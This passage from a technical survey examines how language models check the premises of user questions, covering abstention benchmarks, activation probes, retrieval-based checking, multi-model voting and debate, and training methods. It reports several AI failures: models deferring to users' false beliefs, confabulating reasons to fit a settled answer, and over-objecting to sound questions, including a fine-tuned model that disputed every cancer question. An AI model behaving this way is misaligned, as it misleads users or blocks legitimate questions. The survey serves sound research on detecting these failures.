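| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 100% | 42.0% | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| S1.1-32B | 100% | 18.0% | 100% | 16.0% |

On GSM8K, the first doubt appeared in the models' reasoning within four steps on average, but they kept going. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,246 tokens per flawed GSM8K problem, compared with 1,226 for a sound one, and used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about ten times as often. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

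Five models without reasoning training declined to answer or asked for clarification on 44% to 55% of the same GSM8K problems, and their replies were much shorter. OpenAI's o1 did as well as the best of them, at 55.7%, so reasoning training doesn't always cause this failure.

The doubt rates probably overstate how well the models recognised the flaws. A passing doubt is much weaker than a verdict. The rates also cover only flawed problems, so a model that doubted every problem, flawed or sound, would score 100%.

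In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the same mismatch across 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises. In one example, a user says a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers counted a response as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out what made the question unanswerable.

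The reasoning traces expressed more uncertainty than the final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. But when the judge could also read the traces, more of the apparent abstentions were on questions the model should have answered, especially for S1.1. So uncertainty in a trace is, by itself, a poor sign that a question is unanswerable.

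Su and Cardie make a similar claim about ambiguity, but their evidence is weaker. They gave ten models 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. GPT-4o called 80.3% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous when asked directly, but it asked for clarification on only 0.5% of them when it just had to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, at 4.9%.

GPT-4o also called about 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, so much of its apparent success at recognizing ambiguity came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones. The researchers measured clarifying questions and refusals but not whether an answer covered several interpretations, so a reply that named the star of each version of a film would count as a plain answer even though it handles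 the ambiguity well.

Most of those models are old, but newer ones still seldom ask for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) gave models instructions, some of them ambiguous, for placing pieces. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification so rarely that it's unclear whether it was asking about the right cases.

A system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model, can help. Kirichenko and colleagues added one that described the situations in which the model should not give a definite answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that were justified didn't fall significantly. That share could be lower in ordinary use, though, because it depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable.

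The simplest way to repair a premise audit is to tell the model that its final answer must mention every premise it marked as false or missing and explain how each one affects the question. Software can enforce part of this by withholding any answer that doesn't mention a rejected premise. Neither step helps if the model marked a flawed premise as true.

### Answers settled before the audit

An audit affects the answer only if the model hasn't effectively chosen the answer before writing the audit. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether models choose their answers before reasoning step by step in the ordinary way. They used five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible or whether a story contains an anachronism.

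They first tried to predict each answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They recorded these at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning. Using 500 training questions, they averaged the activations separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

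w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

This difference, w, works as an internal probe. On 500 new questions, activations that pointed more along w predicted a "yes". The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The probe scored at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and on whether a social action was acceptable. On sports it scored between 0.808 and 0.961. It scored lowest on logical deduction, at 0.688 to 0.878, and reasoning improved accuracy most on that task. For example, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, but on anachronisms only from 87.4% to 87.8%. The models seem to have settled their answers early on tasks they could do without reasoning.

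Prediction doesn't prove that the early signal influences the answer, so the researchers also changed it. While the model wrote its reply, they added a multiple of w to its activations at each step:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". In every case, pushing along w changed more answers than pushing equally far in unrelated directions, and the difference was greatest in the larger models.

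The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. One model that had answered a sports question correctly began to claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, an error Cox and colleagues call confabulation. In other cases, the model stated correct facts and drew the opposite conclusion. In one reply, it noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. These errors resemble the second and third audit failures, so a settled answer could have caused either failure.

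In a sample of 200 changed answers, the judge found false premises alone in 47, a conclusion that didn't follow in 40, and both faults in 108. Strong interventions therefore often damaged more of the reasoning than its premises. The researchers also intervened while the model was writing its final answer, which may account for some of the effect. The experiment shows that an answer-related signal can distort the reasoning, but not how often this happens without intervention.

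The researchers also edited the reasoning itself, which is closer to what someone who writes audits can do. They took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. At most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. When they replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the wrong answer, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, as did 10% to 38% of the answers about social actions.

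So reasoning may still change a model's answer even when the model could have answered without it. This is encouraging for audits because a correct verdict could override an early wrong answer, but there is also a risk that an incorrect verdict could override a right one.

None of this is direct evidence about premise audits, and it may apply less to reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, the probe performed well only on anachronisms, and pushing along w changed barely more answers than pushing in unrelated directions. They suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer while reasoning.

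### Deference, missing knowledge and training

A model may approve a false premise because it goes along with the user, because it lacks the facts, or because its training rewarded definite answers. There is evidence for all three causes, and how much each contributes varies by question.

Comparing the results for different wordings gives an estimate of how many failures are due to deference. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to dispute 41.2% of false claims in demands for a piece of writing, but only 16.0% in neutral questions. Even if every claim it missed in a neutral question was also missed in a demand, missing knowledge alone can't explain the remaining 25.2 points, or about 61% of the failures under the demand. The same calculation gives 43% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-OSS 20B, with the other models in between. Some of these failures may come from willingness to write what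 the user ordered, not acceptance of the claim.

A model can go along with a premise for reasons other than flattery. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Accommodation is accepting a presupposition so that a conversation can continue. For example, someone who hears "my sister is visiting" usually accepts that the speaker has a sister. Epistemic vigilance is the care a listener takes before believing what they hear.

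If models accommodate in the same way, they may accept a false premise because it is in the background of the question. Listing the premise as a separate statement would then help by making it the topic. This explanation would fit the finding from *Won't Get Fooled Again* that models could reject "the sun has eyes" but failed on questions that presupposed it.

Missing knowledge probably matters most for specialist claims. With reasoning on, the models Sathyanathan and colleagues tested correctly disputed 59% to 76% of the false Wikipedia claims but only 33% to 54% of the false scientific ones. They were right about 85% to 93% of the true scientific claims, so they were agreeing with most scientific claims, true or false, rather than guessing at random.

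Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they asked models to check presuppositions. The models tended to reject claims they couldn't verify. Perhaps an uncertain model accepts a premise when its task is to answer and rejects it when its task is to check. If so, an audit would replace one bias with the other unless it gave the model a better way to tell true premises from false ones.

The evidence on training is strongest for questions with no definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. Raising S1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention didn't improve on either of two sets of unanswerable mathematics problems and got worse on one.

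The researchers also examined Tülu 3, a series of open models with saved copies from each stage of training. Abstention generally improved as the models learned from example responses and from human preferences, except on questions that lacked necessary context. It fell after the final stage, which rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. The researchers suggest that a clear reward for correct answers leaves too little incentive to express uncertainty.

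Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation and show how easily one model can pick up the habit from another. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, it wrote longer responses to GSM8K problems and declined fewer of the flawed ones.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sathyanathan and colleagues, whose models all challenged more false claims with reasoning on. But Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training. Reasoning can also help a model recall facts that contradict a false claim, but it can't supply a detail missing from the question, such as the dog's weight. Both results would make sense if reasoning pushes models towards definite answers, because Sathyanathan and colleagues' models also gave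 fewer neutral responses with reasoning on.

### Finding out which failure occurred

Four tests can help separate the failures. None requires access to the model's internal activations.

| Failure | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never lists the premise | Add the premise to the list by hand and continue the audit | The model now rejects the premise and corrects the answer |
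| Confabulated agreement | Ask about the premise alone, then with the user's stated belief reversed | The verdict changes with the user's belief |
| The model flags the premise but relies on it | Compare the audit's verdict with the final answer | The verdict is "false", but the answer assumes the premise |
| The model had settled on the answer | Delete the audit, then separately edit its verdict | The answer stays the same both times |

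A writer can test a premise alone by asking a neutral question in a new request, such as "Did Marie Curie discover uranium?" If the model answers no, it had the information but didn't use it in the audit. If it answers yes, the writer can then test whether the answer depends on what the user appears to believe.

To find out why the audit approved a false premise, the writer can give the model two versions of the question, one in which the user believes that Curie discovered uranium and one in which the user believes she didn't. If the verdict matches the user's belief both times, that suggests deference. If the model approves the premise in both versions, the cause is more likely to be missing or mistaken information. Rewording the audit probably won't fix that, and the model needs evidence from another source.

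The same tests should include a true premise, such as that Curie discovered radium. If a model rejects both this premise and the false one about uranium when asked about each alone, it may be rejecting whatever it has to check. Its correct verdict on uranium would then be weak evidence of what it had learned.

To catch selective support, the writer can also ask the model, in a new request, for the strongest evidence against the premise. If the model replies that a German chemist identified uranium in 1789, the audit left out a fact that would have changed its verdict.

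The audit is easiest to edit if the model writes it in one request and the answer in another. On the Curie question, the writer would change "true" to "false", replace the supporting reasons with a correct explanation, and request the answer again. If the model still gives a date for uranium, the answer doesn't depend on the verdict. Changing only that word is a poorer test because the remaining text would still support the premise.

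Cox and colleagues' experiments show that deleting the audit tests something different from editing its verdict. If the answer stays the same without the audit but changes with the edited verdict, the model didn't need the audit to reach its answer but can still be corrected by it, so better checking could improve the answer. If neither deleting the audit nor editing the verdict changes the answer, the writer should first change how the model uses the verdict, for example by putting the correction at the start of the request for the final answer.

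A single comparison can mislead, because a model may give different answers to the same request. Repeating the unedited version several times shows how much the answer varies by itself. Another useful test is to change a correct verdict on radium to "false". If the model then denies that Curie discovered radium, its answer depends on the audit, and any mistake by the checker could reach the user.

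## Giving the audit information the model does not use by itself

An audit can only improve an answer if its verdicts on the premises are right. A model given only the question and an instruction to check it may accept the false claim that Curie discovered uranium, or reject the true claim that she discovered radium. Changing the instruction mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Reducing both requires better information about which premises are false. Some of that information may already be in the model's internal activations. The rest has to come from outside sources, other models or further training.

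### Signals that separate flawed questions from sound ones

Wagner measured how well several signals distinguish flawed questions from sound ones. He took 500 of each from CREPE, the collection of Reddit questions, and ran five small open models on them. All the questions came from the same forum and neighbouring periods, so a method couldn't do well just by recognising a question's source.

He reports the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Cox and colleagues call AUC. Here, AUROC is the probability that a signal scores a random flawed question as more suspect than a random sound one. A signal that scores every question the same has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. AUROC therefore measures how well a signal separates flawed questions from sound ones, regardless of how readily a model objects.

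The table gives the AUROC of five signals. The first comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its own answer. For the second, Wagner asked the model whether the question rested on a false or mistaken premise and used the probability of "no". The third uses only the words in the question, without a language model, to show how much can be predicted from vocabulary alone. The last two are internal probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. One is a trained classifier, and the other is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question, similar to the probe Cox and colleagues built.

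| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Asking about the premise | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Words in the question | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Trained probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Difference of averages | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

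Confidence was almost useless for detecting flawed questions, because the models answered them about as fluently as sound ones. An audit that runs only when the model seems unsure would therefore miss most false premises. Asking about the premise worked better on four of the models, but they still called most questions sound. Qwen2.5-7B's average probability that a question was sound was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for flawed ones.

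Both probes beat every other signal on every model. The trained probe beats the model's confidence by 0.15 to 0.21, which is the gap Wagner stresses. It beats simply asking about the premise by only 0.04 to 0.08 on four of the five models, and the difference of averages beats asking by 0.08 to 0.13 on the same four. So the activations contain useful information that isn't reflected in the models' verdicts, though less than the gap Wagner stresses suggests.

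Probes score much higher on easier tests. They scored 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. But the two kinds of question come from different sources and differ in vocabulary, and a classifier given only the words scored 0.87. Wagner acknowledges that most of the signal on that benchmark is available from surface features. Some of what the probes learn carries over to CREPE, where probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70.

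### Letting the probe decide when to check

Wagner then tried using the probe as a gate. The model answers most questions normally and gets the instruction to point out a false assumption only when the probe flags the question as suspicious. He calls the pilot pre-registered, meaning that he wrote the hypotheses, design and failure criteria into the script before running it.

Wagner used 120 flawed and 120 sound CREPE questions that the probe had not trained on. When every question came with the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B disputed 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. When the probe selected about 35% of the questions to get the instruction, the model disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. Wagner also gave the instruction to a random 35% of the questions, to check that the improvement didn't come merely from checking fewer questions.

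The last two columns of the table show the share of objections that would be justified, calculated from his rates. The first is for the case where half of all questions are flawed, as in the pilot, and the second is for the case where 13% are flawed, as Wang and colleagues estimate for ordinary use.

| Model and policy | False premises disputed | Sound questions disputed | Justified, half flawed | Justified, 13% flawed |
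|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, always check | 74% | 57% | 56% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random gate | 26% | 20% | 57% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probe gate | 42% | 14% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, always check | 76% | 78% | 49% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random gate | 27% | 27% | 50% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe gate | 41% | 16% | 72% | 28% |

Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples the precision of the challenges. Precision normally means the share of challenges that are justified, and in his figures for Llama this rose from 56% to 75%, an increase of about a third. The claim may be based on the ratio of justified to unjustified challenges, but the probe only raised that from 1.3:1 to 3:1, slightly more than double.

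The smaller gain is still worth having. If 13% of 1,000 questions were flawed, always checking would lead Llama to make about 496 false challenges. The probe gate would cut this to 122, but it would also reduce the number of false premises Llama disputes from 96 to 55. The gate would therefore avoid about nine false challenges for each extra flaw it missed. However, more than two-thirds of the remaining objections would still be wrong.

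An objection also has to include the right correction. If a user asks when Curie discovered uranium and the model replies that uranium isn't an element, it has disputed the question without correcting the mistake. Wagner compared the replies with CREPE's reference corrections, using a model that judges whether one text supports another. By this measure, when the instruction was added to every question, Llama gave the right correction for 47% of the flawed questions and Qwen for 61%. The comparison probably missed some good corrections that were worded differently, so the true figures could be higher.

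Wagner didn't report this check for the gated replies, but he found that the judge accepted 53% of Llama's explicit objections. If the same share holds for the gated replies, only about 22% of flawed questions would get an explicit objection with the right correction.

The results call for caution for other reasons too. With 120 questions of each kind, the 42% could be off by about nine points either way and the 14% by about six. The models are also small, and Wagner asked for ordinary answers in a few words, cut them off at 24 tokens, and counted only explicit denials. The models had little room to correct a premise, which may be one reason they disputed none without the instruction. A model that already corrects many false premises in its ordinary answers would gain less from a gate.

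The pilot compared the probe only with a random gate. Wagner could also have used the model's own probability that the premise is false as a gate. That probability scored 0.65 for Llama, against 0.73 for the trained probe. This gate wouldn't need access to activations, so it's the only version many writers could build. It would probably do somewhat worse than the probe, but nobody knows how much worse.

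A stricter gate holds back most sound questions too. In a separate test on CREPE, Wagner set the probe's threshold so that the model would answer at most 15% of flawed questions, with a statistical guarantee. He obtained the guarantee for four of the five models. On new questions, those four let through 7% to 9% of the flawed questions but only 9% to 25% of the sound ones. If all the remaining questions went to an audit like his, most of the sound ones would come with the instruction that made Llama dispute 57% of sound questions.

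To build such a gate, a writer needs a model whose activations they can read, which rules out most commercial services. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect flawed and sound questions from one source, preferably the people who will use the system.
2. Run the model on each question and record its activations at the end of the prompt.
3. Train the probe on one part of the collection.
4. Choose the threshold on a second part, and measure the results on a third.
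5. Send suspicious questions to the audit and the rest to the ordinary prompt.

This approach needs little computing power. Wagner ran everything on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory, and scoring 1,000 questions with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters took 15 to 30 minutes. Labelling enough questions would usually be harder.

Some methods change activations instead of reading them. FAITH, the method that switches off certain attention heads, made little difference in Wang and colleagues' tests, but they reused heads chosen for questions about films because of earlier evidence that the effect carries over to other tasks. Heads chosen for the questions being tested might work better. FAITH would still switch off the heads for every question, with nothing to exempt questions whose premises are sound.

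### Checking each premise against a source

A probe can only draw on what the model has already learned. If the training data left the model with a wrong idea about uranium, the audit needs a source. Yuehan Qin and colleagues, in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, check premises against a knowledge graph before the model answers. On the Curie question, their method would work as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the question's claim in logical form, as a relation with its arguments: Discovered("Marie Curie", "uranium").
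2. A search program, the retriever, looks for the most similar facts in the graph. It might return a triple such as (Marie Curie, discovered, radium).
3. A model reads the logical form and the facts, and answers only "Yes" or "No" to whether the question contains a false premise.
4. After a "Yes", software adds "Note: This question contains a false premise." to the question. After a "No", the question stays as it is. The answering model then replies.

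The logical form leaves out wording that could interfere with the search. Two annotators each checked 100 of GPT-4o-mini's conversions and gave every one full marks, though the questions were simple.

Qin and colleagues tested the third step on three datasets. KG-FPQ has yes-or-no questions about films and other art, CREAK has claims that combine facts with common sense, and FEVER has claims to check against Wikipedia. All three include both true and false claims. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. "Connected facts" means the retriever returned a linked part of the graph instead of the single closest triple.

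| Dataset | What the checker received | False claims flagged | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-FPQ | Question only | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| KG-FPQ | Logical form and closest fact | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| KG-FPQ | Logical form and connected facts | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| CREAK | Claim only | 72.5% | 10.3% |
| CREAK | Logical form and closest fact | 88.4% | 7.4% |
| CREAK | Logical form and connected facts | 92.8% | 16.2% |
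| FEVER | Claim only | 18.8% | 1.5% |
| FEVER | Original wording and retrieved text | 96.1% | 38.8% |
| FEVER | Logical form and retrieved text | 94.1% | 16.3% |

Retrieval reduced both missed false claims and wrong flags on true ones on KG-FPQ, and also on CREAK when it supplied the closest fact. No change to an audit's wording has done this reliably. On FEVER, retrieval made the checker catch five times as many false claims, but also wrongly flag about ten times as many true ones. The logical form more than halved those wrong flags compared with the original wording.

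However, the tests included very few true claims. Nearly all the percentages for KG-FPQ fit a test of 90 false claims and 15 true ones. The 1.0% doesn't fit, and the reported overall accuracy implies that it should be zero. Even zero false alarms in 15 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. On FEVER, the percentages suggest that the researchers tested 137 claims without retrieval and 100 with it, so part of the difference could come from using different sets of claims.

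The choice of checker also mattered, because a model can misread good evidence. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced GPT-4o-mini on KG-FPQ, it flagged 60% of the true claims when given the connected facts, but 13.3% when given only the closest fact.

Qin and colleagues then measured the accuracy of six models' final answers. The full method raised accuracy by 1.0 to 8.6 percentage points over answering directly. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, from 83.8% to 92.4%, but it also reached 92.4% without retrieval when the prompt only warned that the question might contain a false premise. The full method scored 0 to 2.8 points higher than the best alternative for each model.

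These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "no" would score about 86%. The researchers made six flawed versions of each sound question, so about six in seven questions are flawed, and the right answer to every flawed question is "no". The breakdown by type of question is more informative. With the method, every model answered more flawed questions correctly, while four answered more sound ones correctly and two answered fewer.

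The questions also differ from most that an audit has to handle. One from Qin and colleagues asks whether Hercules is in the cast of a *Lord of the Rings* film, which states the claim to be checked directly. More often the claim is only assumed, as in "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?", where the audit has to notice the assumption that she discovered it. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about comparing a claim with a source, but little about finding the claim.

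One of the researchers' examples shows a risk of searching for a matching fact. The question is whether *The Dark Knight* received an award at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards, and the closest triple states that it received one at the 81st Academy Awards. A film can win at both, so the triple doesn't contradict the claim, yet the checker flagged a false premise. The verdict was correct, but apparently only because the checker treated a missing fact as a false one, which works only if the source is complete. With an incomplete source, the same method would lead it to challenge true premises. This may be part of the reason web search barely improved the verdicts on true premises in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

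An audit with retrieval should therefore have separate labels for "the source contradicts this" and "the source doesn't mention this". Only the first should lead the model to dispute the premise. The audit should also tell the model what is wrong, which the researchers' one-line note doesn't do. A note such as "The source credits Curie with radium and polonium, and Martin Klaproth with uranium" gives the answering model the correction and lets it detect whether the checker has misread the source. Qin and colleagues didn't test a longer note.

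### A second model as the checker

An organisation that can't supply a good source may be able to supply a better checker. The evidence that this helps is thin but encouraging. In Han and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 answered better with a check from GPT-4 than with its own. A specialised checker isn't necessarily better than a general model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MiniCheck accepted only 40% of the true Syn-QA² presuppositions when given four passages, fewer than Llama-3-8B did.

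Several checkers can also vote. The best recent evidence comes from a different task, deciding how prediction markets ended. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave 1,189 yes-or-no questions about real events to three models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model (GPT-5 Nano in the thesis's text, GPT-4o in its tables). For each question, all three models received the same set of up to ten sources.

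The best single model was right on 82.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on 82.9%, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence on 83.4%. The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than the best single model, at three times the cost.

Voting gained so little because the models made the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three models that are each right 82% of the time would be right about

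0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

or 91% of the time. In reality, when DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*. None of the ten sources mentioned him as a host, so all three models answered no, and all three were wrong. Like the checker in the film example, they took silence as a denial. More checkers with the same evidence won't fix that.

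Disagreement among the models was more useful than their vote. When all three agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. When they agreed with high average confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. An audit could therefore dispute a premise only when its checkers agree that it is false, and look for more evidence when they split. Nobody has measured how well that works on premises, and checkers from different companies may well all tend to reject true ones.

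### Discussion among several models

Kota also tested letting the checkers discuss a premise before they voted. Each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning, and answered again. The final accuracy was 76.1%, lower than any single model's. Kota attributes this to "persuasive error propagation", in which one model's confident but wrong reasoning leads another to change a correct answer.

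His own counts don't support that explanation. Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed during the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers can't account for a drop of more than six points. The answers were already worse before the discussion began. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% in the run without discussion. The discussion run used different prompts, which may be the cause. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that discussion did much harm or that it helped.

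*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that discussion can lose information. The researchers gave groups of models 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 questions about the news. They split the background of each case into single facts and marked those that could change the judgement. Each model received some of the facts and an opening position, and the group discussed the case for three rounds. The researchers then checked which facts still appeared in any model's output.

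Before the discussion, the models' outputs contained practically all the important facts. Afterwards, between about a fifth and almost three-quarters of those facts were missing, depending on the model, the type of case and who could read whose messages. On the news cases, GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the facts when every model could read every message, and 19.2% when the models went through three rounds without any contact. So most of the loss came from the exchange rather than from repeated rewriting.

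The facts that survived also tended to be more general than the ones that disappeared, which made them less useful for an audit. For example, one checker might start with the fact that Klaproth identified uranium in 1789, and the group might end up with the statement that Curie did pioneering work on uranium. That statement is true, but it doesn't expose the false premise.

Mixing models from different companies helped less than Wan and colleagues suggest. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the important facts in the news cases, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT versions. But in full discussion, groups using only one model kept 64.8% (Gemini 3), 71.5% (Qwen 3.5) and 32.2% (GPT-4.1). The mixed group did little better than their average of 56%. Which models are used seems to matter more than whether they are mixed.

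The researchers also instructed one member of the group to spread a false claim. GPT-4.1 spotted every such claim when it read the full article alone. In discussion, where each honest member had only part of the article, 58.9% of the final outputs contained the false claim. When the claim spread early, only 12.6% of cases ended without it. This is closer to what Kota describes, a confident error that passes from one model to others, although here the researchers planted the error.

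These were debates about contested issues, not checks of single premises, and a fact missing from a final statement may have been left out for brevity. Even so, the results favour a simple arrangement in which the checkers work separately and the answering model receives their original evidence, not a summary of a discussion among them. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that a vote among independent answers beat a debate with the same number of responses.

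Generating many answers and choosing among them doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Verification Trap* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters attempted programming tasks that contained a false premise, and the method selected one program from what appear to be 64 attempts. The false premise lowered the selected program's score by 6.0 to 13.3 percentage points. The score of the best available program changed less, ranging from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 0.7.

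Most likely, the models still wrote a correct program among the 64, but the selection step picked a wrong one more often. The largest model lost the least, but it still lost 6.0 points. A checker that reads a flawed request may accept its premise just as the answering model does, so it is probably safer to give the checker only the premise, as a neutral question.

### Training the model to notice flawed premises

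The last option is to change the model itself, so that it needs no gate, source or second opinion. An early attempt, *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023), trained models on flawed and sound questions from its dataset, FalseQA. It also mixed in ordinary questions from another dataset, ARC-DA, so that the models wouldn't lose the ability to answer.

That precaution isn't enough if the two kinds of question look different. Wang and colleagues followed the same recipe, with ARC-DA as the source of sound questions, and their trained model disputed every sound question about cancer. Wagner's word-based classifier is an easy way to detect this problem before training. If a classifier that uses only vocabulary can separate the flawed examples from the sound ones, as Wagner's largely could on SelfAware, a language model can learn the same shortcut.

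More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained less after training that rewarded only verifiably correct answers. A natural remedy is to also reward the right response to a question that cannot be answered as written.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) applies this to missing premises. Instead of giving a plain answer, the model can ask for the missing information, give a conditional answer, or decline. The researchers train two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection. They keep the original, answerable problems and create versions with a premise missing. Both kinds therefore come from one source, which avoids the mismatch that spoiled the cancer training.

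They also compare the method, called ACA-RL, with a simpler one called IDK-RL, using the same artificial problems, the same number of answerable problems and the same computing budget, which makes it a fair test of whether the richer set of responses is worth having. If asked how much ore Curie needed for a gram of radium, a model trained with IDK-RL would say "I don't know", while one trained with ACA-RL would give a formula and ask for the ore's radium content.

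*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a related method, GRIL. The researchers hid premises in mathematics problems and labeled each one as essential or redundant. This distinction matters for an audit because a model shouldn't stop to ask for a detail that doesn't affect the answer. The researchers then tested how well models detected a missing premise under different limits on the number of turns. The untrained model was unstable with few turns and improved gradually with more. Models trained with GRIL did better at every limit, and the larger ones came close to their best results within a few turns.

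Early detection would address the failure that Fan and colleagues observed in DeepSeek-R1, whose output expressed doubt about a problem within a few steps but continued reasoning for thousands of tokens. But a high detection rate on incomplete problems, like a catch rate, has to be reported with the share of complete problems on which the trained model stops to request information it doesn't need.

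Both methods rely on missing premises being easy to create. A program can delete a sentence from a solvable problem, and the correct label follows from the deletion. False factual premises are harder to train on. A researcher can replace "radium" with "uranium" in a question about Curie, but the model can recognise the error only if it already has the right information. If it doesn't, the example may teach it one fact about Curie, or it may teach it to object whenever a question mentions her. Training is therefore most promising where the flaw is visible in the text. For claims about the world, the audit will probably still need a source.

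## Testing an audit before relying on it

An audit that works on one set of questions may do little on another, as PreWoMe's results on Cancer-Myth and CREPE showed. A writer therefore has to test an audit on the questions it will actually face, in this order:

1. Collect matched pairs of flawed and sound questions from the intended use.
2. Estimate the base rate from a separate random sample.
3. Run four versions of the prompt on the same questions, several times each.
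4. Score each step of the audit, then the final answer.
5. Check the automated judge against human labels.
6. Measure the added tokens and delay, and count the replies that hit the length limit.
7. Calculate whether the catches are worth the false challenges.

The writer should decide beforehand what result would rule the audit out, as Wagner did for his pilot. Otherwise, a bad result is easy to explain away.

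### Collecting the questions

The two questions in a matched pair should differ as little as possible, like "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" and the same question about radium. The writer can build some pairs by repairing the premise of real flawed questions from the system's records, and should build others by breaking a premise in real sound questions. If every sound question were edited, the model might respond to signs of editing instead of to the premise.

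Pairs also prevent an audit from scoring well just by objecting to a topic, as Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model did with cancer. If a word-based classifier like Wagner's can easily separate the flawed questions from the sound ones, the pairs aren't similar enough. The writer should not look at some of the pairs while drafting the audit, and should use only those for the final test.

The pairs can't be used to estimate the base rate of flawed requests, because half the questions in them are flawed by design. To estimate it, two people should separately label a random sample of real requests. The sample should include requests without a question mark and requests that only an expert can judge, both of which Wang and colleagues left out of their WildChat sample. If the true rate is near 13%, measuring it to within three percentage points takes about 480 requests.

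### Four versions to compare

- Direct answer. The model gets the ordinary prompt.
- Unrelated instruction. The model gets an instruction as long as the audit that has nothing to do with premises, such as to comment on the question's spelling, tone and reading level before answering. It should lead the model to write about as much as the audit does.
- Audit. The model lists the premises, judges them and answers.
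- Audit with correct verdicts. Software replaces the model's list and verdicts with ones that people have written, and the model answers from those.

These invented results show how to read the comparison:

| Version | Flawed questions disputed | Sound questions disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10% | 1% |
| Unrelated instruction | 18% | 2% |
| Audit | 60% | 20% |
| Audit with correct verdicts | 85% | 1% |

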